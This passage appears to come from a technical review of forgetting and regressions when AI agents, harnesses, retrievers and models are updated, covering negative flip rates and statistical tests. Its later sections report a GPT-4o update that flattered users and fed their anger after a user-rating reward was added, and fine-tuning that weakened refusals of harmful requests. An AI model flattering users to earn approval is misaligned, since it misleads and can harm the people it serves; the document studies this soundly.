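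With GPT-5.1, the unconstrained workflow ended with an average score of 41.8% on the simple tasks, and the constrained one ended with 52.8%. On the complex tasks held back for testing, the unconstrained workflow scored 23.9% and the constrained one scored 33.4%.

The 11-point gap on simple tasks compares two revised workflows with each other, so it shows how much the constraint helped, not how far the unconstrained workflow's performance fell. Yu and colleagues report that simple-task performance degraded and plot how it changed, but their tables, including those in the appendix, give only the final scores.

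The comparison also covers only 68 tasks: 14 simple airline tasks, 30 retail tasks and 24 telecom tasks. GPT-5.1's percentages correspond to 27 successes without the constraint and 35 with it, and the airline difference of 7.2 points comes from a single task. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the overall difference would be about 8.5 points, so chance could explain that difference. The smaller GPT-5 nano also did better with the constraint, completing 36 tasks compared with 31 without it.

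The complex-task result is stronger. The unconstrained workflow succeeded on 30 of 145 tasks and the constrained one on 48, although 16 of the 18 extra successes were in retail. At least part of the problem was overfitting, because trading old abilities for new ones should have made the unconstrained workflow better at complex tasks. The optimiser's repairs for a few dozen training tasks did not help with other tasks of the same type.

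The other three experiments used different tasks:

- For skills, the agent worked through algebra, geometry and number theory in turn, with the 30-skill store. The constrained version merged related skills and protected useful old ones from deletion.
- For weights, small models answered questions on anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry, and trained adapters on their own correct solutions. The constraint was a penalty on changing weights that had mattered earlier.
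- For memory, the agent kept a written collection of strategies for mathematics problems and revised it while learning geometry. The constraint protected entries that had repeatedly proved useful.

The table gives final scores on early tasks, which for skills and weights means the first subject in the sequence.

| What changed | Model | Earlier tasks | Unconstrained | Constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
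| Workflow | GPT-5.1 | Simple customer service | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Workflow | GPT-5 nano | Simple customer service | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| Skills | GPT-5 nano | Algebra | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Skills | GPT-4o mini | Algebra | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights | Qwen3-0.6B | Anatomy | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Weights | Llama3.2-3B | Anatomy | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Memory | Average of two models | Three areas of mathematics | 81.6% | 83.3% |

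The constrained version scored higher in every row, but by less than two points outside the workflow experiment. Yu and colleagues report an average from before the new updates only for memory. With the model's weights frozen, that average fell slightly from 83.9%, by 2.3 points with unconstrained updating and 0.6 points with constrained updating.

### Abilities that come and go

Comparing final scores also misses anything an agent loses and later regains. Vassilyev and colleagues looked for such changes on 57 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They revised the playbook 30 times and ran the agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on all 57 tasks at every checkpoint.

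Each improved version of the loop solved every task at some point, but no single playbook solved them all. The best playbook solved 53 tasks (93.0%). To measure recent losses, Vassilyev and colleagues counted the tasks that the agent had solved at least once in the last five checkpoints but was now failing. In the two steadiest runs, these averaged 12.3% and 12.8% of the set, or about seven tasks at any time.

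The agent later regained most of the tasks it had lost, between 76% and 96% depending on the run. The lowest figure came from the run with the fewest recent losses, in which the reflector had to classify each failure and identify its cause. This led to careful edits that seldom caused losses, but the agent regained a smaller share of the tasks it did lose than in the other runs.

Some of this movement is random variation rather than forgetting. A language-model agent can solve a task once and fail it on the next attempt with the same playbook, and a measure that counts one success in five checkpoints will record some of those failures as losses. The recovery rates are as consistent with random variation as with real forgetting and relearning.

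The loss was clearer on RewardBench2, which tests how well a model ranks responses. The plain version of the loop revises the playbook after one failure at a time. With GPT-5.4 Nano, it lowered accuracy on held-out examples from 67.2% to 62.7%. The type of task had not changed, so newer tasks cannot have displaced older ones. Vassilyev and colleagues suggest that the added step-by-step rules interfered with the model's judgement, which was better without them.

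When they ran each task several times and gave the reflector a successful run alongside a failed one, accuracy rose to 77.8%. This fits the earlier point about missing evidence, because the reflector now had evidence of what the playbook was already getting right. The change helped much less on most other benchmarks and made almost no difference on one.

Another method keeps a list of failed tasks for the agent to retry. A task leaves the list after enough consecutive successes, so the list helps the agent finish learning difficult tasks but does not protect abilities it has already learned. Removing the list from the full combination of methods lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's score on a web-research benchmark from 51.3% to 33.3%, but slightly raised the score in two of the eight test settings.

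Kang and colleagues measured losses across a sequence of different tasks and tested what happens when an agent must reject changes that cause them. After each round, an optimiser proposes changes to the agent's harness, which includes its prompts, memory, skills and routing rules. The agent adopts a change only if it improves performance on the current task and produces valid output. A further condition uses *anchors*, which are examples kept from earlier tasks, and limits how many the current harness solves but the proposed one fails. Kang and colleagues compared a limit of zero with no limit.

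They define forgetting as the drop from an earlier task's best score to its final score, averaged over the earlier tasks. The table gives forgetting in percentage points and the final score as an average over all tasks.

| Tasks and model | Forgetting, no limit | Forgetting, limit of zero | Final score, no limit | Final score, limit of zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 10.94 | 2.64 | 62.98 | 61.74 |
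| Text reasoning, Qwen3.6-27B | 7.87 | 1.27 | 66.15 | 62.00 |
| Text reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.45 | 0.39 | 60.13 | 61.25 |
| Text reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.40 | 0.27 | 76.10 | 70.65 |
| Image tasks, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.81 | 0.22 | 67.96 | 68.92 |

Without a limit, forgetting ranged from almost nothing to 11 points, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the tasks and the model. The limit reduced forgetting in all five experiments but lowered the final score in three. In the second row, the protected agent finished with the same score the model had achieved without harness learning. It forgot little partly because it had gained little, and Kang and colleagues warn against reading a forgetting score without considering what the agent learned.

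In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash experiment, a middle setting, which allowed each update to break one anchor, gave the highest final score, 63.46, with 1.22 points of forgetting.

A limit of zero did not eliminate forgetting, because the anchors are only a sample. The way the agent chooses them may also weaken the protection. A language model selects the anchors and prioritizes failures, among other cases, but an anchor can be lost only if the current harness solves it, so a stored failure offers no protection until a later version solves it.

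The household result needs particular caution because the limit was a judgement rather than a strict count. Repeating old tasks could alter the simulated environment, so a language model judged from past records whether to accept each change. The measured forgetting of 10.94 and 2.64 points does come from actual test runs.

### A software fault or interference

Harnesses contain program code, and an agent that edits its own code can break it. The result may look like catastrophic forgetting.

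Zheng and colleagues studied an agent that could edit the prompts, tools, memory and middleware in its harness. Middleware is code that runs around the calls to the model and can insert messages into the conversation. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stayed fixed. The agent went through 80 tasks five times, updating its harness after every 20. The tasks mixed command-line work with difficult mathematics and physics questions. Zheng and colleagues saved the harness after each pass and later ran every saved version on all 80 tasks.

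| Saved version | Tasks solved, of 80 | Run errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 34 | 4 |
| After pass 1 | 38 | 7 |
| After pass 2 | 37 | 8 |
| After pass 3 | 42 | 6 |
| After pass 4 | 6 | 66 |
| After pass 5 | 43 | 5 |

After the fourth pass, the agent failed at nearly everything it had been able to do, but 66 of the 74 unsolved tasks ended in a run error rather than a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues traced most of these errors to the middleware, which was inserting messages in the wrong format. The software running the agent required each message to be an object of a particular type, with its content divided into blocks. The nineteenth update corrected the type but left the content as plain text, and the twentieth corrected the content too. The final version solved 38 tasks that the broken one had failed, and failed only one that the broken one had solved.

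This was forgetting by the definition used so far, and a user would not care about the reason. But a software fault has to be found and fixed differently from interference between tasks. The message fault affected new tasks as much as old ones. The agent solved 1 of the 20 tasks in its current batch before the last repair and 10 afterwards, so a developer who tested only on the current buffer would have noticed the fault. Interference, by contrast, can damage old tasks while the current score rises. The message fault also involved no conflict between old and new abilities, so one correction could restore dozens of unrelated tasks without giving anything up.

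Interference is easier to see in a comparison of the initial and final versions, after the repair. The final harness solved 13 tasks that the initial one had failed, and failed 4 that the initial one had solved. Those 4 losses did not all follow the same course:

- A physics or mathematics question went wrong after the first pass, and no later version solved it.
- Another such question alternated between success and failure before failing in the last three versions.
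- A programming task also alternated, and ended in failure.
- A data-processing task remained solved through the first three passes, then ended in a run error in both of the last two versions.

Only the first of these looks like a lasting loss that began with an ordinary edit, and even that could be chance, because each version attempted each task only once. Zheng and colleagues suggest that new constraints and longer verification steps led the agent away from some solutions that used to work. Yu and colleagues describe the same mechanism for added checks. One gain was a programming task that the agent had failed because it left an extra compiled file in the output folder. The agent added a rule to clean up such files and solved the task after the third pass. It then failed it again because of the message fault, and solved it once the fault was gone.

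A message fault also broke another run, in which Zheng and colleagues trained the agent only on mathematics and physics questions. Its success rate on held-out tasks reached 47.3% after the third pass but ended at zero. The agent had repeatedly strengthened the middleware that made it verify its answers, and that middleware inserted messages in a format the software no longer accepted, which stopped every task before the model could start. In a different run, which updated the agent after every 10 tasks, a configuration file eventually passed a setting that the corresponding code did not recognise, and all 10 tasks in the batch failed.

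A harness can also stop working well when someone changes the model it runs on. Zheng and colleagues let the agent develop a harness with GPT-5.4, which raised that model's success rate on held-out tasks by 5.5 points. When they used the same harness with GLM-5.1, that model's success rate was 7.3 points lower than with its original harness. The additions to the GPT-5.4 harness were mostly checks on finished files, but GLM-5.1 more often failed by reasoning or researching at length without producing a file.

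## How average scores hide newly broken answers

Developers usually report the average score before and after an update. For Zheng and colleagues' harness, those averages would have shown a gain of nine tasks but hidden the four that the agent could no longer solve.

### Four outcomes for each test item

If a team runs the old and new versions on the same test, each item has one of four outcomes. It is *kept* if both versions get it right, *fixed* if only the new version does, *broken* if only the old version does, and *never right* if neither does. Researchers call a broken item a *negative flip*, and the *negative flip rate* is the number of broken items divided by the number the old version got right.

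Suppose a test has 1,000 items. The old version gets 800 right, and the update fixes 80 and breaks 60.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 740 kept | 60 broken | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 80 fixed | 120 never right | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but 60 of the 800 answers that were correct before the update are now wrong, a negative flip rate of 7.5%. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the number of answers fixed and the number broken. Accuracy would also rise by 2 points if an update fixed 20 answers and broke none, or fixed 200 and broke 180.

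Even the 2-point gain is uncertain. McNemar's test checks it by comparing the two counts of changed items. If the update had made no difference to overall accuracy, a changed item would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and we would expect about 70 of each. The test statistic is

(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = 20² / 140 ≈ 2.9

This statistic is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and gives about 2.6 here. Neither version uses the 860 items on which the two models agree, because these contain no information about a difference. If the update had fixed 20 answers and broken none, the same 2-point gain would have a statistic of 20, which is strong evidence of a real improvement.

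The average also doesn't show where the losses are. If the 60 broken items were spread evenly, a category of 50 items would contain about three. Suppose instead that 40 of them are in one such category, say questions about time zones. The old version got 45 of these 50 right, and the update fixed none of the other five. Accuracy in that category falls from 90% to 10%, but on the other 950 items it rises from 79.5% to 85.8%, and the overall gain is still 2 points.

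The McNemar statistic for the time-zone questions alone is 40, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A team that tests many categories should still set a stricter threshold for each, because at the 5% level about one in twenty unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can break an item without forgetting anything, by guessing correctly before the update and incorrectly after it. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) estimate how many items break this way. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly among the k options. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 wrong ones on average, so a model with accuracy a gets (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the items right by luck.

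They also assume that guesses before and after the update are independent. The share of items that break by chance is then

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

If F is the share of all items that broke, the corrected figure is

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

If two models answer yes-or-no questions at random, each gets half right, and the first model answers a quarter of the items correctly that the second gets wrong. F_chance is also a quarter, so the corrected forgetting is zero.

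Harmon and colleagues illustrate the formula with a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, where raw forgetting is 10%. They give the corrected value as about 6% and repeat this figure in the version they published at the ICLR conference in 2026. But F_chance is (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2%, so the formula gives 8%.

If the 1,000 items in the earlier example had four options each, the formula would subtract 12 of the 60 broken items as luck. It would also subtract 12 from the fixed items, so the net gain would stay the same.

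This correction may be much too small, because the independence assumption is doubtful. When the old version had to guess on a question, the new version often has to guess too. Its chance of a wrong answer is then 75%, but the formula uses its overall error rate of 18%. If the old version had also been guessing on every question that the new version guesses on, luck would account for about 45 of the 60 broken items. There are also errors in the other direction, for example because a model that tends to repeat its earlier guess will flip less often.

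### Forgetting in common training pipelines

Harmon and colleagues applied the correction to nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 public benchmarks covering about 100 subjects. The table shows some of their results as percentages of all items. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, and a base model has not had this tuning.

| Training | Model | Broken | Fixed |
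| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ, 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Further reasoning training, little data | LIMO, 32B | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Further reasoning training, much data | OpenThinker2, 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
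| Further reasoning training, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Further reasoning training, much data | OpenMath2, 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting moderate when it affects 10% to 20% of items and low when it affects fewer. Most combinations showed low or moderate forgetting, well below what many earlier studies of catastrophic forgetting would suggest. They infer that the usual laboratory experiments, which train a model on a sequence of separate tasks, differ in important ways from how developers train language models. The worst results in the table came from models trained on a single domain, while the OpenThinker models were trained on a broader mixture of data.

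Even when forgetting is low, an average score can hide some of it. Continued pretraining on code broke 9.5% of logic items for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and fixed 9.7%, so average accuracy barely changed. On common-sense questions, it broke 9.0% and fixed 13.8%, so the average rose. Losses were also uneven across subjects. Instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 broke 10.8% of items overall but 25.3% in the "culture" group, which has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

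Some of the forgetting was a change in how models presented their answers. Models trained for code reasoning sometimes gave a number when the test asked for an option's letter, or put the answer inside Python code. This still counts as forgetting, but a better program for extracting answers would reduce the measured amount. In a separate test, code models appeared to forget much more when the prompt contained no worked examples showing the answer format.

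The choice of denominator affects comparisons between models. Continued pretraining on code broke the answers to 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% of all items for Qwen models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with no clear trend. But the larger models answered more items correctly before this training. As a share of those correct answers, after allowing for guesses, the losses fall steadily with model size, from about 13% to 9%.

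### Predicting which answers an update will break

Harmon and colleagues compared models before and after one stage of training, while Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive public releases. Their main results cover five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each version answered each item once, always choosing the most probable next token.

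| Benchmark | Type of task | Change in accuracy, points | Negative flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K | Simpler mathematics | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval | Programming | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
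| MBPP | Programming | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but in all 30 the new version got some questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. In the most extreme case, the update from Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, the new version failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems that the old one had solved, even though accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

These rates include lucky guesses, which matter most on GPQA, where accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, 61 of GPQA's 448 items broke. Harmon and colleagues' formula predicts about 63 from guessing alone, so the 41.5% flip rate is no evidence that the model forgot anything. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the formula predicts that guessing would account for only about 110 of the 365 items that broke in the same update.

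Sheng and Lu wanted to predict which items would break, so that an operator could send them to a person or back to the old version. They scored each warning signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen broken item as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence in the new version's answer scored between 0.82 and 0.85.

But this comparison used only items that the old version had answered correctly, and an operator usually doesn't know which those are. When all items were included, the score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence probably also picks out many questions that neither version can answer.

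On programming and harder mathematics, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the old and new versions assigned to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. The old version's confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, but on HumanEval the scores for this prediction ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, so the broken items were not simply those that were hard for the old version.

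Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old version, in three cases:

- For Gemma 2 on HumanEval, a signal based on KL divergence caught 5 of the 17 broken items and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Low confidence caught none.
- For Llama 3.1 on MBPP, comparing probabilities caught 31% of the broken items but left accuracy unchanged, because the old version also failed items that the update had fixed.
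- For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, low confidence caught 40% of the broken items. A signal based on KL divergence caught 27% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

The signals were chosen after the results were known, so an operator would have to choose and calibrate one on separate data. For now, these signals are too unreliable to replace a direct comparison of the two model versions.

### Replacing a search component

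Average scores can also hide losses in other parts of a system. Many systems use a *retriever*, a search component that finds passages for the language model to read. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) started with BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with a query, and replaced it separately with three neural retrievers, BGE, E5 and SPLADE. They counted a search as successful if the top results included at least one relevant passage.

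With ten results per search, E5 raised the number of successful searches on Natural Questions, a set of 3,452 queries, from 1,600 to 2,959. It fixed 1,422 searches but broke 63 of the 1,600 that had worked before, a negative flip rate of 3.9%. On FiQA, a smaller set of financial questions, successes rose from 306 to 433, but E5 broke 38 of the original 306, or 12.4%. Irankhah and Arif tested 45 combinations of retriever, question set and number of results. Every combination broke some searches, though it fixed more than it broke. When only the top result counted, the negative flip rate ranged from 8.6% to 37.5%.

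Slight adjustments to BM25's own settings provide a baseline for how many searches a minor change breaks. On Natural Questions, two such adjustments broke 20 and 23 of the 1,600 successful searches, while replacing BM25 with a neural retriever broke 63 to 97.

The negative flip rate depends heavily on how success is defined. HotpotQA questions require information from more than one passage. The rate on this set was about 2% when finding one relevant passage counted as success, but between 12.3% and 17.3% when the search had to find every relevant passage.

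A broken search does not always break an answer. Irankhah and Arif gave a 7-billion-parameter language model the passages from each retriever for the 143 HotpotQA searches that BGE broke. The model answered only 24 of these questions correctly with BM25's passages, and it got all 24 wrong with BGE's. On an equal number of questions where both searches had succeeded, 9 correct answers became wrong, so some answers would have changed even without a broken search.

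BGE and E5 also differed in which previously successful searches they broke. On Natural Questions, 60 searches broke only under BGE and 26 only under E5, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test). E5 may have broken fewer partly because its training had included Natural Questions. On FiQA, E5 broke more searches than BGE, and the difference was statistically significant for lists of 20 and 50 results. A team that chose a retriever because it did well on Natural Questions could therefore pick the one that breaks more of its users' searches.

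### Flips without an update

Some flips come from the same random variation seen in the playbook experiments. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same version can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. If its chance of a correct answer is p, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is 0.5 and 9% when p is 0.9.

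In the 1,000-item example, suppose the old version always gets 700 items right, always gets 100 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 200. Its expected score is 800. If a team ran it twice and treated the second run as a new version, about 50 items would break and 50 would be fixed, a negative flip rate of about 6.3%. The real update broke 60, only about 10 more, and the number that break between two runs of the same version varies by about 6 either way.

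Comparing the old version with itself in this way shows how many answers break by chance, which is the baseline for judging an update. Chance can break only a limited number of answers in one category. If a version gets 90% of a 50-item category right on average, a rerun will break at most 4.5 answers on average. So the 40 broken time-zone questions would be a real loss, even though the baseline for the whole test is high.

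Setting the *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero makes a model choose the most probable token every time. Flips can still occur because tiny numerical differences between runs may change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), an experiment on web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between passing and failing when the same model ran twice at temperature zero. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found changes in only 0.7% to 2.7% of items on a simpler test, in which models had to choose the right tool calls. Long tasks have more points at which two runs can diverge. The baseline varies between tests, so a team has to measure it on its own tasks.

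The prompts must also stay the same, because in the audit, rewording them without changing their meaning caused at least 11 times as much variation as rerunning them. Using a language model to grade the answers adds more flips. In one set of repeated gradings at temperature zero, reported in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), the grader's verdict changed on 16.2% of items.

Several runs of each version give a better estimate than one. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points with the update. Sheng and Lu had measured a fall of 0.6 points for the same update, but they used a different selection of questions and asked them differently. Cacioli classified 11.0% of the questions as reliably better and 10.3% as reliably worse. In physics, about three questions got worse for every two that improved.

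Single runs at temperature zero flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of those had not changed reliably over the ten runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 items that had changed reliably.

Cacioli's threshold for a reliable change is probably too low, however. It treats a difference of two correct answers in ten as reliable, but an item with an unchanged 50% chance of success would differ by at least that much about half the time. The larger changes are more convincing. Among the items Cacioli classified as changed, the median difference was five answers in ten, which an item with an unchanged 50% chance would reach only about 4% of the time.

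The smaller the test, the larger a loss must be for a team to detect it above the baseline. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of items needed. If 5% of items flip between identical runs, a test needs about 185 items for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, and 477 for a rise to 8%. A category with only 50 items can therefore reveal a collapse like the one in the time-zone questions, but not a gradual decline.

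## Losses that the test set does not cover or that appear later

Comparing two versions item by item reveals negative flips only in behaviour the test covers, and only if the damage exists when the team runs the test. A new version can pass every test and still be worse at something nobody measured. Training can also leave it with a weakness that does not affect its scores until the next update.

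### What the usual benchmarks leave out

Developers mostly test knowledge, mathematics, programming and the ability to follow instructions. *CapTrack*, an evaluation framework from researchers at Thomson Reuters and several European institutes, combines 28 existing benchmarks to cover more of what users notice. It sorts behaviour into three groups:

- *Can* is what a model is able to do under ideal prompting. It includes knowledge, reasoning and robustness, such as still answering correctly when a question is reworded or in another language.
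- *Will* is what the model does by default, such as how long its answers are and which requests it refuses.
- *How* is how reliably it carries out instructions, for example by keeping to a format, using tools correctly and staying consistent over a long conversation.

The researchers trained seven models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on mixtures of general and legal or medical data, and reported each change relative to the original model's score. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on a test of instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. A team that tested the model only in English could have missed this loss.

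Across the models, robustness and default behaviour worsened most. Multilingual scores fell most in the Llama models, by up to 29.4%. The table gives average changes in other measures after instruction tuning on the legal mixture.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| How much of the relevant content answers cover | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
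| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullet points, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Ordinary benchmarks would have shown some of this, such as Gemma's loss of knowledge, but not the much larger changes in how the models write.

Some changes in the table are not losses but trade-offs that depend on the use, as *CapTrack* acknowledges. A lawyer, for example, may prefer shorter answers. After instruction tuning, the Gemma models' willingness to attempt incomplete requests fell by 54.9%, which *CapTrack* counts as forgetting. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company deliberately rewarded its reasoning model for admitting that it could not complete a task when essential information was missing. So someone has to decide which default behaviors are worth keeping before a test can show that an update broke them.

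The training method affected forgetting more than the subject of the training data did. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Under matched conditions, it caused average losses of under 3%, compared with 12.7% for instruction tuning. Replacing the legal mixture with general instruction data did not consistently reduce forgetting. DPO still lowered the Llama models' refusal of unsafe requests by 7.1%.

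### Harmless training can weaken refusals

A team that adapts a model for programming or office work has little reason to test whether the model still refuses to help with a robbery. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know that their fine-tuned models have become less safe.

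In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The type of training data strongly affected how much refusals weakened. With low-rank adapters on seven of the models, Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs. Dolly, another general set, did so in 18 of 21, and a set of programming instructions in 15 of 21. School mathematics and medical exam questions had little effect, except that the mathematics set weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B. Llama 3.1 complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before this training, and with 34% to 59%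 after only 1,600 examples from one of the three instruction sets.

The subject of the training data predicts the risk poorly. *CapTrack* found losses after medical training, and *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares a Llama model with two medical versions of it. The original gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of high-risk medical queries, one medical version to 4.8%, and the other to 61.2%. *SafeTune* (2026) covers 16 combinations of model and subject and concludes that developers should measure each checkpoint they release.

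Some of the damage may be temporary. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models for five passes through each dataset. On tasks with checkable answers, harmful responses generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended close to their starting rates. Cao and colleagues stopped after 1,600 examples, well before one full pass through any of these datasets, so they may have tested their models while harmful responses were temporarily more common. But the recovery was on tasks such as mathematics and science questions, and most of the damage that Cao and colleagues found came from training on general instructions.

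Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a measurement error that exaggerates the problem. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter sometimes responded to harmful requests the same way, and an automatic safety judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. This error is unlikely to explain the results of Cao and colleagues, whose judges had a separate label for incoherent text.

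### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an untested behaviour going wrong in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

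The account does not include weights for these signals, but invented numbers show how the shift could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank reply's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3w. Once w exceeds 2/7, or about 29%, the flattering reply scores higher and training favours flattery, even though the primary signal has not changed.

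Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, were generally favourable, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

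The A/B test was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn better ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its replies are good for the user.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

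OpenAI then changed its review process, promising to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

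The new reward appears to have favoured the unwanted behaviour directly, so this was not purely a case of forgetting, where the damage is a side effect of learning something else. OpenAI also describes its post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, so the new version may never have learned its predecessor's restraint. But the gap in testing is the same as for forgetting. Comparing old and new answers would have exposed the change only if the test had included conversations that invite flattery.

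### Equal scores until the next update

More tests do not reveal a weakness that has yet to affect any answer. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) found such a weakness in models trained on repeated examples.

Some developers teach a model to reason with about a thousand worked solutions or fewer, shown many times. Two well-known recipes, s1 and LIMO, repeat theirs 5 and 15 times. To find out whether repetition has a hidden cost, Sheikh trained adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Three models each received 140 updates of 32 examples:

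- The *drilled* model saw 579 solutions to 579 problems, each about eight times.
- The *once-trained* model saw 4,480 solutions to 4,480 problems, each once.
- The *fresh-solution* model saw the drilled model's 579 problems as often as the drilled model did, but almost always with a new solution.

Sheikh tested the models on 221 competition problems, with four attempts at each. The test opened each model's reasoning block, the part of the output where it works through a problem before answering. The base model already solved 94.7% of the problems this way, so the training taught it little or no new mathematics. The training did increase how often the models opened the block unprompted, from 39% of answers for the base model to all answers for the drilled and once-trained models.

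Each model's adapter was then trained further on other data. The first test was one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions. Two harsher tests used only 20 updates but tripled the learning rate, one with everyday instructions and the other with puzzles whose answers showed no reasoning. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| | Base | Drilled | Once-trained | Fresh-solution |
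| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the later stage | 94.7 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| After one pass of instructions | 94.5 | 86.0 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| After harsher instruction test | 95.6 | 59.3 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| After harsher puzzle test | 91.7 | 22.5 | 94.8 | 94.2 |

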